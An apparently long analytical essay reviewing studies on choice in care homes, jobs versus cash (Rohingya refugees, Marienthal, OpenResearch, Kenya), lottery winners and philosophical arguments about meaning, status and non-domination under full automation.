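In the 1970s, the psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin suspected that nursing-home residents decline partly because staff make every decision for them. They tested this in a Connecticut home and reported the results in *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976). As World Database of Happiness' *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)* describes, they took two floors with similar residents and randomly assigned a treatment to each. On the fourth floor, the administrator told residents that they were responsible for themselves, and they could choose a plant to look after and a night to see a film. On the second floor, she told residents that the staff were responsible for them. They also got plants, but nurses watered the plants and staff picked the film night.

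Three weeks later, 93 per cent of the fourth-floor residents had improved on the researchers' overall measure, compared with 21 per cent on the second floor. After eighteen months, 7 of the 47 fourth-floor residents had died, compared with 13 of the 44 on the second floor. Harvard Magazine's *Mindfulness* (2010) says that the plants and choices lengthened residents' lives, and that nearly every introductory psychology course teaches the study.

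The study can't support that. Rodin and Langer overstated the statistical significance of the difference in deaths and published a correction in 1978. If the treatment had done nothing, a gap this large would still arise about one time in ten. That calculation also treats the 91 residents as independent cases, although residents on the same floor shared nurses, neighbours and infections. One very good nurse on the fourth floor, or a flu outbreak on the second, could have produced the whole difference.

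The psychologist Richard Schulz (1976) assigned residents of a retirement home individually to four groups, but each group had only ten people. Students visited three of the groups for two months. The first group decided when the student came and for how long. The second had visits on the same pattern and was told the times in advance but did not choose them. The third had the same visits unannounced, and the fourth had none. Residents who chose the times became healthier and more active than those who had surprise visits or no visits, but so did residents who were only told the times. Being able to look forward to a visit seems to have mattered as much as controlling it.

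After the students stopped visiting, Schulz and Barbara Hanusa checked on the residents over the next three and a half years. Those who had chosen or known the visiting times declined sharply, while those who had had surprise visits or none stayed about the same. Each group had only ten people, so a few unlucky illnesses could explain the difference. Still, it is a warning about control that somebody else grants, because the residents who chose their visiting times could do so only while the researchers kept sending visitors.

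Later trials have also been small. *Effects of a Control-Relevant Intervention on Nursing Home Residents' Perceived Competence* compared 14 residents who got more chances to make decisions with 14 who heard about the home's commitment to caring for them. Those with more control felt more competent and thought better of themselves. Knight, Haslam and Haslam (2010) followed 27 residents who were moving to a new building, and found that those who chose the decor of its shared rooms as a group were happier there. Shier and colleagues (2014) reviewed American programmes that give residents more say in their daily lives and found mixed results. Choice probably makes residents feel better, since it did in most of the small trials, but small trials with disappointing results often go unpublished.

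### The same money with and without a job

*The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) reports the clearest test so far of whether work benefits people apart from the pay. The study took place in Bangladesh, in the camps of Rohingya refugees, about 750,000 of whom crossed from Myanmar in 2017 and 2018. The law bars them from formal jobs. The researchers randomly assigned 745 adults to three groups for eight weeks. One group worked about three days a week for an average of 450 taka ($5.30) a week. A second received the same amount for answering a five-minute weekly survey, and a control group answered the survey for 50 taka. In the camps, 450 taka was enough to at least double what a person could consume.

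The workers walked round their part of the camp four times a day, marking on picture sheets what fifteen of their neighbours were doing. The work took about two and a half hours a day. The researchers told the workers that aid agencies needed the information to plan services.

Hussam and colleagues combined seven measures, including depression, stress, self-worth and sense of control, into an index of wellbeing. Work raised the index by 0.21 points, while cash alone raised it by 0.06, which could be due to chance. Workers were also ten percentage points less likely to be depressed than the control group, and their symptoms eased more than those of Rohingya mothers had after a year of weekly counselling. When the researchers offered another week of work, about 70 per cent of the workers were willing to do it unpaid. More than half turned down 200 taka for answering a short survey so that they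 could work for no pay.

This is strong evidence against the view that people without work mainly lack money. It is weaker evidence for Jahoda's list of latent benefits. Workers had only about half a conversation more per day than people who got cash. Giving some of them a calendar of their shifts made no difference, and those who had been most idle beforehand gained no more than the rest. The clearest change was that workers felt more valuable to their families, and nearly all of that change was among men. Work also reduced men's depression substantially, while cash alone, if anything, made it slightly worse. Women gained modestly from both. Cash also made women more likely to think they should have a say in household decisions, whether or not they had worked for it.

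These results give reason to doubt that idleness would stop being harmful once nobody had a job, because work helped the refugees even though most of their neighbours were also out of work. But Rohingya men grew up expecting to provide for a family, and a camp offers few other ways to feel useful. Men who grew up without that expectation might gain less from a job.

The refugees also believed that somebody needed their information. Under full automation a camera could collect it more cheaply, and the workers would know that. Even so, Hussam and colleagues cite a study in which 94 per cent of workers in jobs that sociologists consider useless or alienating found their work meaningful. Those workers might feel differently if they knew that a machine was standing idle so that they could work.

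Losing the job did no visible harm. Six weeks after it ended, former workers were still less stressed than the control group. They had known from the start that the job would last only eight weeks.

### A job guarantee in Marienthal

In October 2020 the public employment service of Lower Austria began offering a job to everyone who had been out of work for at least nine months in Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes Marienthal. Kasy and Lehner (2025), in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, matched the first 62 people into similar pairs and drew lots to decide which member of each pair would start four months earlier. After about eight weeks of training, some took subsidised jobs with ordinary employers, but most joined a new social enterprise, where they renovated furniture, tended public gardens or helped elderly neighbours. Nobody refused a job, although they could have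 done so without losing their benefits.

By February 2021 the early starters had an average income of €1,280 a month, compared with €888 for those still waiting. They rated their wellbeing at 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.58. The table shows both groups' scores for worries about money and the five latent benefits. Higher scores are better, and the last column gives the chance of a gap at least this large if the programme had no effect.

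| | Early starters | Still waiting | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom from money worries | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.3% |
| Recognition from others | 0.75 | 0.62 | 3% |
| Activity | 0.67 | 0.56 | 6% |
| Social contact | 0.65 | 0.57 | 12% |
| Shared purpose | 0.62 | 0.55 | 16% |
| Time structure | 0.72 | 0.67 | 17% |

Only 43 people answered these questions, so the scheme may have had effects that the survey was too small to detect. The averages also understate the effect of having a job, because the early starters had been employed for only about half the days since the programme began. Depression and anxiety improved slightly, but chance could explain the change.

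Money worries eased most, as Fryer would have expected. But participants got a job and a pay rise together, so the figures can't show how they would have felt with the extra €392 and no job. A group given only the money might not have cost much more per person, since the employment service's extra spending was no greater than the rise in participants' incomes.

The early starters didn't rate their social status any higher than people who were still waiting did. This may be because the promise of a job had already helped those waiting. Kasy and Lehner surveyed long-term unemployed people in similar towns with no such scheme and found that they had lower status and wellbeing than the people in Gramatneusiedl who were about to start. Only about a third of those approached in the other towns replied, so this comparison is weaker. If it is right, a credible promise of work can restore some of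 a person's sense of status before the job starts.

A year later most of the gains remained. Long-term unemployment in the municipality had almost disappeared, and there was no sign that the scheme had pushed other people out of work.

### A thousand dollars a month

Cash alone did little for the refugees' wellbeing, but they received it for only eight weeks. OpenResearch, a non-profit research group that Sam Altman helped to fund, organised a much longer trial in Texas and Illinois. For three years from 2020, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month and 2,000 others received $50 a month. All were between 21 and 40. The larger payments came to about 40 per cent of what an average participant's household had earned before the trial.

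*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, revised 2026) estimates that the payments reduced recipients' participation in the labour market by 4.1 percentage points and their working time by one to two hours a week. OpenResearch's *unconditional cash study*, a summary for the public, reports a 2-point fall in employment, and by either estimate most people carried on working. The trial began during the pandemic, and both groups earned more as the economy recovered. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* reports that average household income, excluding the payments, rose from about $30,000 to $46,000 among recipients and to $51,000 in the comparison group.

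Recipients spent most of the time they gained on leisure, though this may not be true of younger ones. According to *With Stronger Income Support, Young Adults Shifted Focus From Work to School*, by the American think tank CBPP, people in their twenties replaced most of their lost working time with education. Vivalt and colleagues found no significant effect on how many people completed a degree.

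Wellbeing rose in the first year but had fallen back to the comparison group's level by the second. Stress and mental health also improved at first and then slipped back. Recipients still had at least a year of payments to come when the gain disappeared, so worry about the payments ending is unlikely to explain it. They may have got used to the money. Recipients went to the dentist more often and reported 20 per cent less drinking that interfered with their responsibilities, but their physical health did not measurably improve.

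Recipients of the payments had a better outside option, but on average they did not end up in better jobs. One said the money made it possible to be "picky" about jobs, and recipients were more likely to budget, make plans and insist on interesting work. Yet Vivalt and colleagues could rule out even small improvements in working conditions, and a rise of more than 58 cents in hourly pay. Perhaps employers had no reason to offer more, because they could hire somebody who wasn't receiving the payments. The money also had no effect on political participation, although recipients came to see work as more important.

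Finland's trial came closer to testing the effect of removing conditions from benefits without adding much money. In 2017 and 2018 the government paid 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month, about the same as the basic unemployment benefit, whether or not they looked for or found work. In a survey towards the end of the trial, recipients rated their satisfaction with life at 7.3 out of 10, compared with 6.8 among other unemployed people. This is a large difference for so little extra money, and it fits the finding that unemployed Germans felt better once they retired. But only 31 per cent of recipients and 20 per cent of the comparison group answered the survey, and happier recipients may have been more likely to respond.

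### Twelve years of payments in Kenya

The charity GiveDirectly is running the longest trial. In 44 Kenyan villages it promised every adult about $0.75 a day for twelve years, starting in 2018. Adults in 80 other villages got the same amount for two years, those in 71 got about $500 at once, and 100 villages got nothing. Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Basic Income*, report what had happened after nearly two years, when people in all three kinds of paid village had received roughly the same amount. (Two of the paper's authors are unpaid directors of GiveDirectly.)

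People did not work less. In the villages with the twelve-year promise, households worked slightly more hours than in villages that received no payments, though the difference could be chance. They spent less time working for others and more on their own businesses, and the villages' combined business income, before counting the family's own labour as a cost, was about 50 per cent higher. This is encouraging, but the villages were poor and agricultural, and people there had many uses for a little capital. Under full automation, a new shop could not make a profit if a nearby machine-run shop charged less.

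The payments also improved people's mental health. In the villages that received no payments, 47 per cent of people had symptoms that suggested depression. The share was 8 percentage points lower with the twelve-year payments, 7 points lower with the two-year payments and 4 points lower with the lump sum. Regular income therefore seems to have helped more than a single payment. But people whose payments were about to stop did nearly as well as those who expected another ten years of them, so the survey detected little added benefit from a long guarantee.

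The twelve-year payments may also have made people feel less in control of their lives. Banerjee and colleagues write that the treatment "seems to disempower the households even as it makes them happier". If so, this is what we would expect if the care-home picture were right. But the fall in their sense of control was only about 1 per cent of the average score, and chance fairly often produces such a result in a study with dozens of outcomes. Later surveys would need to find the same fall before anyone gave it much weight.

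The promised payments run until about 2030. GiveDirectly's *What we know so far about the long-term impacts of cash* (2026) describes early results from a separate Kenyan programme of lump sums. Up to seven years later, recipients were still spending about 12 per cent more than similar households. The charity expects ten-year results within a year. These will show whether a single payment can have lasting benefits, but not how people fare when they depend on payments permanently.

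Chan and colleagues conclude that purely material help such as a basic income is valuable but "highly insufficient" for wellbeing. The refugee experiment and the short-lived gain in the United States support this conclusion. The Kenyan results are more favourable to cash, probably because the villagers were so poor. In a fully automated economy where everyone received a good income, most people would be more like the Americans, for whom another $1,000 a month soon stopped making much difference to how they felt.

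### What the participants could still rely on

All these people lived in economies that needed labour. An American who gave up her job in 2021 knew that she would need another when the payments stopped in about two years. Participants therefore had good reason to keep working and little reason to build a life without work. A lifetime income might lead many more people to stop working, but it might also give them time to find friends, skills and standing outside a job. The trials could therefore overestimate how much people would work and underestimate how good they would feel.

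The Kenyan trial comes closest to a universal income because it pays every adult in a village. But the villagers still have their land and businesses, and the Kenyan government still needs farmers, workers and taxpayers. The villagers have no leverage over GiveDirectly, which doesn't need anything they produce and pays them because its donors want it to. If the payments stopped, the villagers would be poorer, but they could go back to living like their neighbours in villages that receive no payments.

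Researchers can randomly vary what people receive and whether they have to work for it, but not whether a government needs its citizens. These trials therefore can't show whether a government that stopped needing its citizens would keep paying them.

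## Whether people want to stop working: surveys and lottery winners

The cash trials paid too little, or for too short a time, to let most people give up work for good. Pollsters can ask people what they would do if they had enough money to live on for life, and some lottery winners do receive that much. Most people say they would keep working, and most winners do, but the size of the majority depends heavily on the question asked and the amount won.

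### What people say

In December 2025 Ramamurti, a former economic adviser to President Biden, published *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*, with results from a poll by Blue Rose Research, a firm that advises Democrats. The poll asked 12,000 Americans to imagine a world in which robots and AI did almost all paid work. Chan and colleagues report that 67 per cent said people need jobs to have purpose and dignity. Young people and non-voters were the most likely to welcome the freedom to pursue their own interests, but even among them fewer than 30 per cent did.

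Respondents also preferred a guaranteed job to a basic income, though the middle-aged were more evenly split. When Blue Rose Research asked a similar question in March 2026 (*AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, 2026), 54 per cent wanted the government to make sure there were new jobs for workers who lost theirs to AI, and 17 per cent wanted it to give people money. But the jobs were described as "good-paying" and the money as only enough for "basic needs", so someone who cared only about income would have chosen the job.

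*Polling as Propaganda* (2026), by ITIF, a Washington think tank that generally favours new technology, dismisses the March report as a "messaging document" because the report ends by ranking political adverts by how much they help Democrats. That ranking is a good reason to read the questions carefully, but it doesn't explain why Trump voters also preferred jobs to money, by 51 per cent to 13.

People can value jobs and still support automating some of them. Americans would let AI take 30 per cent of jobs as it is now, and 58 per cent if it became better and cheaper than people, according to Allwork.Space's *Americans Support AI Taking 30% Of Jobs, According to New Study* (2026), though they resisted handing over work that involves care or trust. In a December 2025 poll, Rasmussen Reports' *Just 23% Think Artificial Intelligence Could Do Their Job*, 64 per cent thought AI was likely to do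 most American jobs within 25 years. In Britain, 53 per cent of the public want retraining programmes and the same share want a tax on companies that replace workers with AI, Euronews (2026) reports. Retraining would be no use under full automation, so many of these people are probably thinking of partial automation.

Since 1973 the General Social Survey, an American study, has asked workers whether they would keep working if they had enough money to live as comfortably as they liked for the rest of their lives. Usually about seven in ten say yes. In 2013 Gallup asked American workers what they would do if they won $10 million in a lottery, and two-thirds said they would keep working. The share who said they would stop was 31 per cent, down from between 39 and 44 per cent in polls before the 2008 recession, perhaps because people value a job more when they have recently feared losing it.

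Attitudes also differ between countries. About 90 per cent of Israeli workers said in 1981 and 1993 that they would go on working, according to For Work / Against Work, an online collection of research. In Britain, a quarter of people said in 2008 that work was not important in their lives. *To work or not to work* reports that in 1999 Britain was the only European country where at least a fifth said so.

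The World Values Survey and its European counterpart have included a question on whether it is humiliating to receive money without working for it, and agreement varies widely between countries. But the question does not specify where the money comes from, and someone who would be ashamed to claim welfare may be happy to accept an inheritance. If so, Moravec may have been right that it matters whether a government calls its payments a pension.

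### What lottery winners do

Chan and colleagues report that between 85 and 89 per cent of lottery winners kept working in studies from the United States and Sweden. The American study with the largest prizes is *Work Centrality and Post-Award Work Behavior of Lottery Winners*, by Arvey, Harpaz and Liao, who wrote to people who had won the Ohio and Iowa lotteries between 1985 and 1999. Prizes averaged $3.63 million, or about $7.2 million in 2026 money. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Powerball numbers*, 85 per cent of these winners were working, including 63 per cent who stayed full time with the same employer, 11 per cent who went part time and 10 per cent who started a business.

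Only 16 per cent of the winners who received the questionnaire returned it, and the final sample was 117 people. Their prizes ranged from $23,000 to $31.8 million, so a few jackpots raised the average and many winners could not have afforded to retire.

*Gambling Windfall Decisions* (Furaker and Hedenus, 2009) reports that fewer than 12 per cent of Swedish lottery winners quit. About 24 per cent took unpaid full-time leave, often for just a few weeks, and 16 per cent shortened their hours. Sixty-two per cent made none of these changes. But the average prize was just under $400,000 in today's money, so a winner who drew 4 per cent of that each year would have less than $16,000 to live on.

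More people quit when the prize is large enough to replace a salary. The journalist Clark (2012), in *New house, Audi, Jacuzzi (then back to work)*, reports on research for Britain's National Lottery covering about 3,000 people who had won at least £1 million. Of these winners, 59 per cent gave up work straight away and 19 per cent carried on. The American sociologist H. Roy Kaplan's results varied widely. In his 1978 study, which Arvey and colleagues cite, nearly 80 per cent of million-dollar winners had quit. In his later survey of 576 winners, only 11 per cent had stopped working, including about a quarter of the millionaires. The figure of 85 to 89 per cent is therefore a poor guide to what people would do if they never needed to earn again.

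Lottery winners were more likely to keep working if they had rewarding jobs or saw work as a central part of their lives. Arvey and colleagues found that seeing work as central mattered more among those who had won more, presumably because people with smaller wins had to work whatever they thought of it. However, they measured this attitude after the win, in some cases more than a decade later, and people who had quit might have come to care less about work by then. Kaplan found that labourers, machine operators and sales staff were less likely to keep working than managers and professionals.

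### Evidence from tax records

Tax records include winners who don't reply to surveys. *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth* (Golosov, Graber and colleagues, 2023) uses them to compare 90,731 working-age Americans who had won at least $30,000 with people who would win a few years later. For every $100,000 won, the share of winners with a job fell by 3.7 percentage points. It fell by 5.2 points among the poorest quarter of winners and by 2.3 among the richest quarter. The richer winners' earnings fell by more, largely because those who stayed in work earned less.

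That is a big response, because $100,000 spread over the rest of a 44-year-old's life is worth only about $4,000 a year. The $40,000 income discussed earlier is ten times as much. If the effect grew in proportion, about 37 in every 100 people would stop working. The true number would probably be lower, because Golosov and colleagues found that each extra dollar has less effect as prizes get bigger.

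They also estimate that households earn about 50 cents less for each extra dollar a year they draw from their winnings. The OpenResearch trial's results imply a similar figure, about 44 cents. Lottery players may be unusual, but in this respect they seem to behave much like the low-income Americans in the trial.

Swedish lottery winners cut back on work less than American winners. In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues compared people who had the same chance of winning in the same draw but won different amounts, so only luck determined who won more. A prize of a million kronor, about $140,000, reduced the working week by 1.3 hours and the share of people in work by about 2 percentage points. The American estimate implies a fall in employment of about 5 points for the same sum. Swedes already have long holidays and generous parental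 leave, so they may have less need to use a prize to take time off. Dutch winners also cut their hours but seldom left work altogether, according to *Labor Supply Effects of Winning a Lottery* (2015).

Having more money and less work seems to suit people. Stockholm University's *A large lottery win makes us more content with life* reports that winners of large prizes in Sweden were more satisfied with their lives than people who had won little or nothing. The researchers think the money was a strong reason and that shorter working hours may have been another.

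### Working hours since 1930

Keynes expected his generation's grandchildren to choose more time off as they grew richer, but the working week has changed little. American factory workers averaged about 42 hours a week in 1930 and average about 40 now. Across all jobs, allowing for holidays and part-time work, Americans work about 1,800 hours a year, or 35 a week. Even Germans, who work some of the shortest hours in the world, average about 26 a week.

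Stella suggests that people still work long hours because most were never offered a fifteen-hour week on decent pay, rather than because they prefer work, or the things it buys, to leisure. An hour of work in American business now produces two and a half times what it did in 1973, so 16 hours are enough to make what once took 40. But an hour of ordinary pay buys only 19 per cent more, leaving housing aside, so a worker would still need to work 34 hours a week to afford the living standard of 1973. Some of this gap comes from the way statisticians measure prices and benefits, and much of the rest reflects gains that went to better-paid workers and to owners.

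Hours worked in American business were 10 per cent higher per head of population in 2024 than in 1973. Much of the increase came from women taking paid jobs, often in place of unpaid work at home, so total work, paid and unpaid, rose by less than 10 per cent.

People now take more of their leisure at the end of life. In 1930 more than half of American men over 65 were still working, compared with about a quarter today, and they now live longer after 65. The economist Cowen (2026), in *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, says that the leisure Keynes predicted came in this form. Someone who works 40 hours a week for 48 weeks a year, from age 20 to 65, and dies at 85 has worked an average of about 26 hours a week over adult life.

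Employers are partly responsible for this pattern. Three people working 15 hours each cost more to train and manage than one person working 45, and in the United States an employer may have to insure all three. Workers also have reasons to concentrate their effort early, since skills and promotions gained at 25 benefit them for decades. Cowen thinks AI has strengthened this incentive for now, because an 18-year-old who is slow to learn to use it will fall behind. Governments reinforce the pattern by paying pensions only from a certain age. The German studies of retirement also suggest that a person of 70 can stop working without losing the respect that a person of 35 would lose.

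### Useless jobs and unpleasant hours

The anthropologist David Graeber argued in *Bullshit Jobs* (2018) that many jobs are pointless and that the people who do them know it. His best-known evidence was a 2015 poll in which YouGov asked British workers whether their job made a meaningful contribution to the world. Half said it did, and 37 per cent said it did not. Spencer (2026), in *Envisioning the Future of Work*, describes a wider group of "post-work" writers who see work under capitalism as always meaningless and want full automation for that reason.

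The share is much smaller when workers are asked a more modest question. The economists Robert Dur and Max van Lent used surveys in which about 100,000 workers in 47 countries were asked whether their job was useful to society. Only 8 per cent said it was not, and another 17 per cent were unsure. A shop assistant may well think she is useful without claiming to make a meaningful contribution to the world. According to an article in Asia Times, the share of Americans who are satisfied with their jobs has risen fairly steadily since 2010.

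People can want a job without enjoying the hours they spend working. The economists Alex Bryson and George MacKerron analysed data from a phone app that asked tens of thousands of people in Britain, at random moments, what they were doing and how happy they felt. People were less happy during paid work than during any of the 39 other activities on the list except being ill in bed.

This is consistent with what people say about dignity. People may value having a job while disliking much of the working day, just as a parent can find most of an evening with a toddler tiresome and still be very glad to have a child. The lottery winners who cut their hours or took a few weeks off seem to have wanted to work less but not to stop. Even a useless job can give a person standing, since her neighbours usually know that she has a job but not whether it achieves anything.

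### If the choice disappeared

Lottery winners who keep working live in a society where a job brings respect and most of their friends are at work during the day. If nobody had a job, fewer people might want one. Attitudes to work might change as well. Asterisk's *After Work, We’ll Have Each Other* argues that before industrialisation people had very little sense that working could be dignified in itself. If that is right, the answer the 67 per cent gave reflects the society they live in, and later generations might answer differently.

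Lottery winners are also in a stronger position than people living on a state payment would be under full automation. They own their prize, so nobody can halve it the following year, as Alaska's governor did with the state's dividend. They can negotiate a four-day week because their employer still needs their labour and they can afford to quit.

Some people would still want a job, and full automation might leave them without one worth having. Luke Pittard won £1.3 million on the lottery in 2006, bought a house, paid for his wedding and went back to work at McDonald's because he missed working there. He could do that because the restaurant needed staff. If machines ran the kitchen, a kind manager might still let him work there, but he would know that he was getting in the way.

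## Philosophical argument: whether comfort without power or status is a good life

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits argued that people in a perfect world would have nothing to do but play, and that this would be the ideal life. In such a world, someone who fried burgers in a kitchen that ran better without him would only be playing at work. Other philosophers think such a life would lack purpose or respect, or would be a poor one if somebody else had the power to end it.

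### Is a life without necessary tasks a good one?

Suits took his hero from Aesop's fable, in which ants spend the summer storing food and a grasshopper spends it playing, then starves in winter. He called the Grasshopper "a working Utopian whose time has not yet come" (quoted in The Marginalian, 2026).

Suits defined playing a game as "a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could carry her ball to the hole, but she uses a club because she wants the difficulty.

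In his utopia, machines supply whatever people want as soon as they want it. People no longer have to overcome any obstacles, so anything difficult they choose to do is a game. One character, John Striver, gets bored and takes up carpentry, although the machines could give him a house at once. Another, William Seeker, does science without looking up the answers that the computers already hold. Their work is as hard as any carpenter's or scientist's.

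Suits also saw why people might hate this. Late in the book, his Grasshopper worries that most people would not find life worth living unless they believed they were doing something useful. The refugees in Bangladesh who turned down money in order to work did believe that aid agencies needed what they collected.

Yorke (2018) argues that Suits's case for utopia fails on its own terms. Suits said that his utopians would never harm one another and that their games must not bore them. Yorke thinks these conditions exclude boxing, which injures people, Diplomacy, in which players have to lie, and snakes and ladders, which is pure luck. They would even exclude chess, since people with endless time could exhaust it. Games like ours would become dull, and if the games were nothing like ours, nobody today could tell whether a life spent playing them was worth wanting. This is a good objection to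 playing games for ever, but people under full automation might still live for only 80 or 90 years, and chess has kept many people interested for that long.

The Irish philosopher John Danaher defended a life of play in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). He thought paid work was bad for most people and welcomed its end, but he worried that machines would also weaken the link between what people do and what happens in the world. People could merge with machines to keep up with them, which he called the cyborg utopia. He preferred a "virtual utopia", in which people pursue goals that matter little outside the activity itself. A football league or a choir would count, even though neither uses virtual reality.

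Danaher argued that people find real goods in such activities, including skill, friendship and achievement. A woman who spends six years learning a Beethoven sonata has done something difficult, even though she could have listened to a better pianist for free. Amateur musicians already know that others play better, and most don't seem to mind.

A surgeon who saves a child achieves something no game can match, however difficult. If machines did all the surgery, nobody could achieve this. That would be a real loss, but hardly a reason to keep the machines out of hospitals, because the child matters more than the surgeon's sense of purpose.

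Bostrom distinguishes two ways people could become redundant. In shallow redundancy, machines do all the jobs. He thinks people could cope by developing a leisure culture, in which schools and customs prepare them for hobbies, art, sport, nature and conversation instead of employment. In deep redundancy, people have no practical reason to make an effort at anything. Tiny robots keep them fit while they sleep, and a machine can edit a new language into their brains, so they needn't exercise or study.

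Full automation requires only shallow redundancy, in which machines do every job in the economy but anyone who wants strong legs still has to climb hills. But the more serious problem may begin well before redundancy is complete. In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *The Path to Utopia, with Nick Bostrom*, Bostrom compares necessity to the exoskeleton that gives a soft insect its shape. Even dull tasks such as paying the rent and brushing one's teeth give life a structure.

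Bostrom is still optimistic. He expects lives of great pleasure and beauty, and suggests that AI could design absorbing challenges for people, which he calls "artificial purpose". He concedes that this would not be enough on one leading theory, by the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, because a meaningful life has to produce something of value and redundant people could not do so. But he asks why loving and appreciating what is good would not be enough. In a review of the book, Matthew Hammerton pointed out that Bostrom doesn't defend this view against its rivals or explain how much pleasure would make up for a loss of meaning.

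Metz's standard may be easier to meet than Bostrom allows, because the value of some acts depends on who does them. If a father sends a robot to his daughter's school play, he has still missed it. A machine also cannot apologise for him or keep his promise to visit a friend. People would still be needed for these acts, but mainly by those who already love them, so this would do little for someone who is lonely.

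Cowen thinks the worry is premature. In his July 2026 talk at Google DeepMind, he predicted that people would have to rebuild every institution, including companies, charities, universities and governments, and would be "drenched in meaning" to the point of exhaustion. He expects making the best use of AI to take much more than a year or two, but less than the 40 years the United States took with electricity. He also thinks people could rebuild the institutions badly. His example is Buffalo, New York, where he finds the buildings from before 1940 gorgeous and the later ones horrible.

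This is plausible for the next decade or two, but we can't infer much from it about full automation. Cowen does not expect mass unemployment, and predicts plenty of jobs collecting data for AI systems and taking part in experiments. If machines could do those jobs and the rebuilding too, the original problem would return. Even before then, a cashier who has lost her job may find the upheaval exhausting but not meaningful.

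One of his examples, arguing over who has the right to govern, could outlast paid work. He expects people to insist on having this argument themselves, even if AI systems argue better. A country whose citizens let a machine settle the question would no longer be governing itself. Politics could therefore give people something necessary to do for as long as they held real power.

### Can everyone have status?

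The economist Fred Hirsch explained in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) why growth can't satisfy every want. Factories can make a washing machine for every family, but only so many cottages fit beside a lake, and only a tenth of the population can be in the top tenth. Hirsch called lakeside cottages and high rank positional goods. People can all spend more on them without becoming better off as a group, just as nobody sees better when everyone in a crowd stands on tiptoe. A degree helps one applicant get a good job, but if every applicant has one, employers start asking for a second.

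In an interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Bostrom gives the example of two billionaires who each want the longest yacht in the world. If one has a 200-metre yacht and the other builds a 210-metre one, the first needs a longer one, and no amount of growth can satisfy both.

Full automation would end some of these contests, such as the one for the best jobs. But only some people could have the cottages by the lake, probably those who owned the most. So even a society that can give everyone a house can't give everyone a high rank.

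The political philosopher John Rawls was more interested in self-respect than in rank. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he called self-respect perhaps the most important of the goods that a just society should distribute fairly. He meant a person's conviction that her plans are worth carrying out and her confidence that she can carry them out. A government can't give her that directly, but it can provide what Rawls called the social bases of self-respect, mainly equal citizenship, with the same rights and liberties for all. She also needs at least one group of people who share her interests and value what she does, and she can have both this and equal citizenship without ranking above anyone else.

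Rawls thought that in a society with many such groups, people would compare themselves mostly with other members of their own. This could make even rank less scarce. In a town of 1,000 people that ranks everyone by income, only 250 can be in the top quarter. But if everyone belonged to five clubs, and doing well in one had nothing to do with doing well in another, about 76 per cent of people would be in the top quarter of at least one. Talents overlap, which lowers the figure (fast runners are often good at football too), but people also tend to join clubs that suit them, which raises it.

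The clubs are also ranked against each other. The best darts player in a village knows that a film star has more prestige, and anyone with a phone can watch somebody far better at their own hobby. Separate status rankings probably help most when people meet in person and care what the others think, as they often do in sports teams, choirs and village committees.

Rawls did not think such groups could fully replace work in the societies he knew. In the 1990s he argued that the government should be the employer of last resort, because people without meaningful work lose their self-respect. In 1988 he had also written that people who surf all day off Malibu must support themselves without public money. He thought it unfair for them to enjoy extra leisure and also live on other people's work. Under full automation, surfers would not be living on anyone else's work, so this reason for looking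 down on them would disappear.

How a government pays people matters too. The philosopher Jonathan Wolff argued in 1998 that some benefits humiliate claimants by making them prove that nobody wants to employ them. A payment that goes to everyone doesn't require such proof.

Work has never given most people high status. In American ratings of occupations from 1989, doctors scored 86 out of 100 and janitors 22. Richard Sennett and Jonathan Cobb interviewed working-class families in Boston for *The Hidden Injuries of Class* (1972). Many of the men had steady jobs and their own homes, yet felt that educated people looked down on them, and partly blamed themselves. In some periods, work has even lowered a person's standing. Aristotle thought manual labourers could not be citizens of the best kind of city, and European aristocrats were proud of living off rents.

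An ordinary job does give people a minimum of respect, because it shows that they support themselves. Unemployed Germans felt better once they retired, which suggests that this respect may be fairly easy to replace. Surgeons and professors would lose more. People who are proud of supporting a family might too, because nobody would need a breadwinner if everyone had their own income.

Equal citizenship would be harder to keep. It gives people status only if their votes decide something, so a government that ignored its citizens would reduce their status as well as their power, even if it kept them comfortable.

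### Is kind treatment enough?

Philip Pettit argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that a slave is unfree even if her master is kind and never interferes with her, because everything she does depends on his permission, which he could withdraw at any time. If freedom meant only that nobody interferes with her, she would be free for as long as the master stayed kind. On Pettit's view, freedom is non-domination, meaning that nobody holds unchecked power over her, even if they use it kindly.

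Pettit's later book *Just Freedom* (2014) uses the example of Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband, Torvald, adores her and lets her do almost anything she wants, but the law and custom of the time let him forbid nearly all of it. Pettit thinks free people should be able to look one another in the eye without fear or deference. Someone in Nora's position has reason to flatter her husband and hide what would annoy him, even if he never uses his power.

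Imagine two care homes with the same food, staff and bedtimes. In one, a kind manager decides everything. In the other, residents can take complaints to an independent tribunal, vote the manager out and move to another home without losing their funding. A visitor might not notice any difference on an ordinary day, but Pettit would say only the second home's residents are free. By the same reasoning, citizens of a fully automated country would be unfree if they received $40,000 a year only because their rulers were generous.

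Someone who cares only about wellbeing also has a reason to prefer the second home, because kindness may not last. If there is a 1 per cent chance each year that a kind ruler will turn cruel or be replaced by a cruel one, the chance of this happening within 50 years is about 40 per cent. Pettit goes further, because he thinks something would be wrong even if the chance were zero.

The best reply is that wellbeing is what ultimately matters. If a resident is healthy, has good friends and enjoys her days, it is hard to say how a power over her that nobody ever uses makes her life worse. And if dependence made people unfree, nobody would ever have been free, because people have always depended on powers they don't control. Today, airline passengers can't check the pilot's decisions, city dwellers can't grow their own food, and a single vote almost never decides a national election.

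Pettit can reply that the pilot does not dominate the passengers, because she has to answer to an airline, a regulator and the courts. But people run those institutions. The philosopher Thomas Simpson argued in "The Impossibility of Republican Freedom" (2017) that enough people could always band together against any one person, so nobody could be free by Pettit's standard.

Non-domination makes more sense as a matter of degree, which depends on how many people would have to cooperate to ruin somebody's life. Obedient machines in the ministries, courts and police would make that number much smaller. The reply is right that everyone already depends on others, but full automation could make that dependence much more dangerous.

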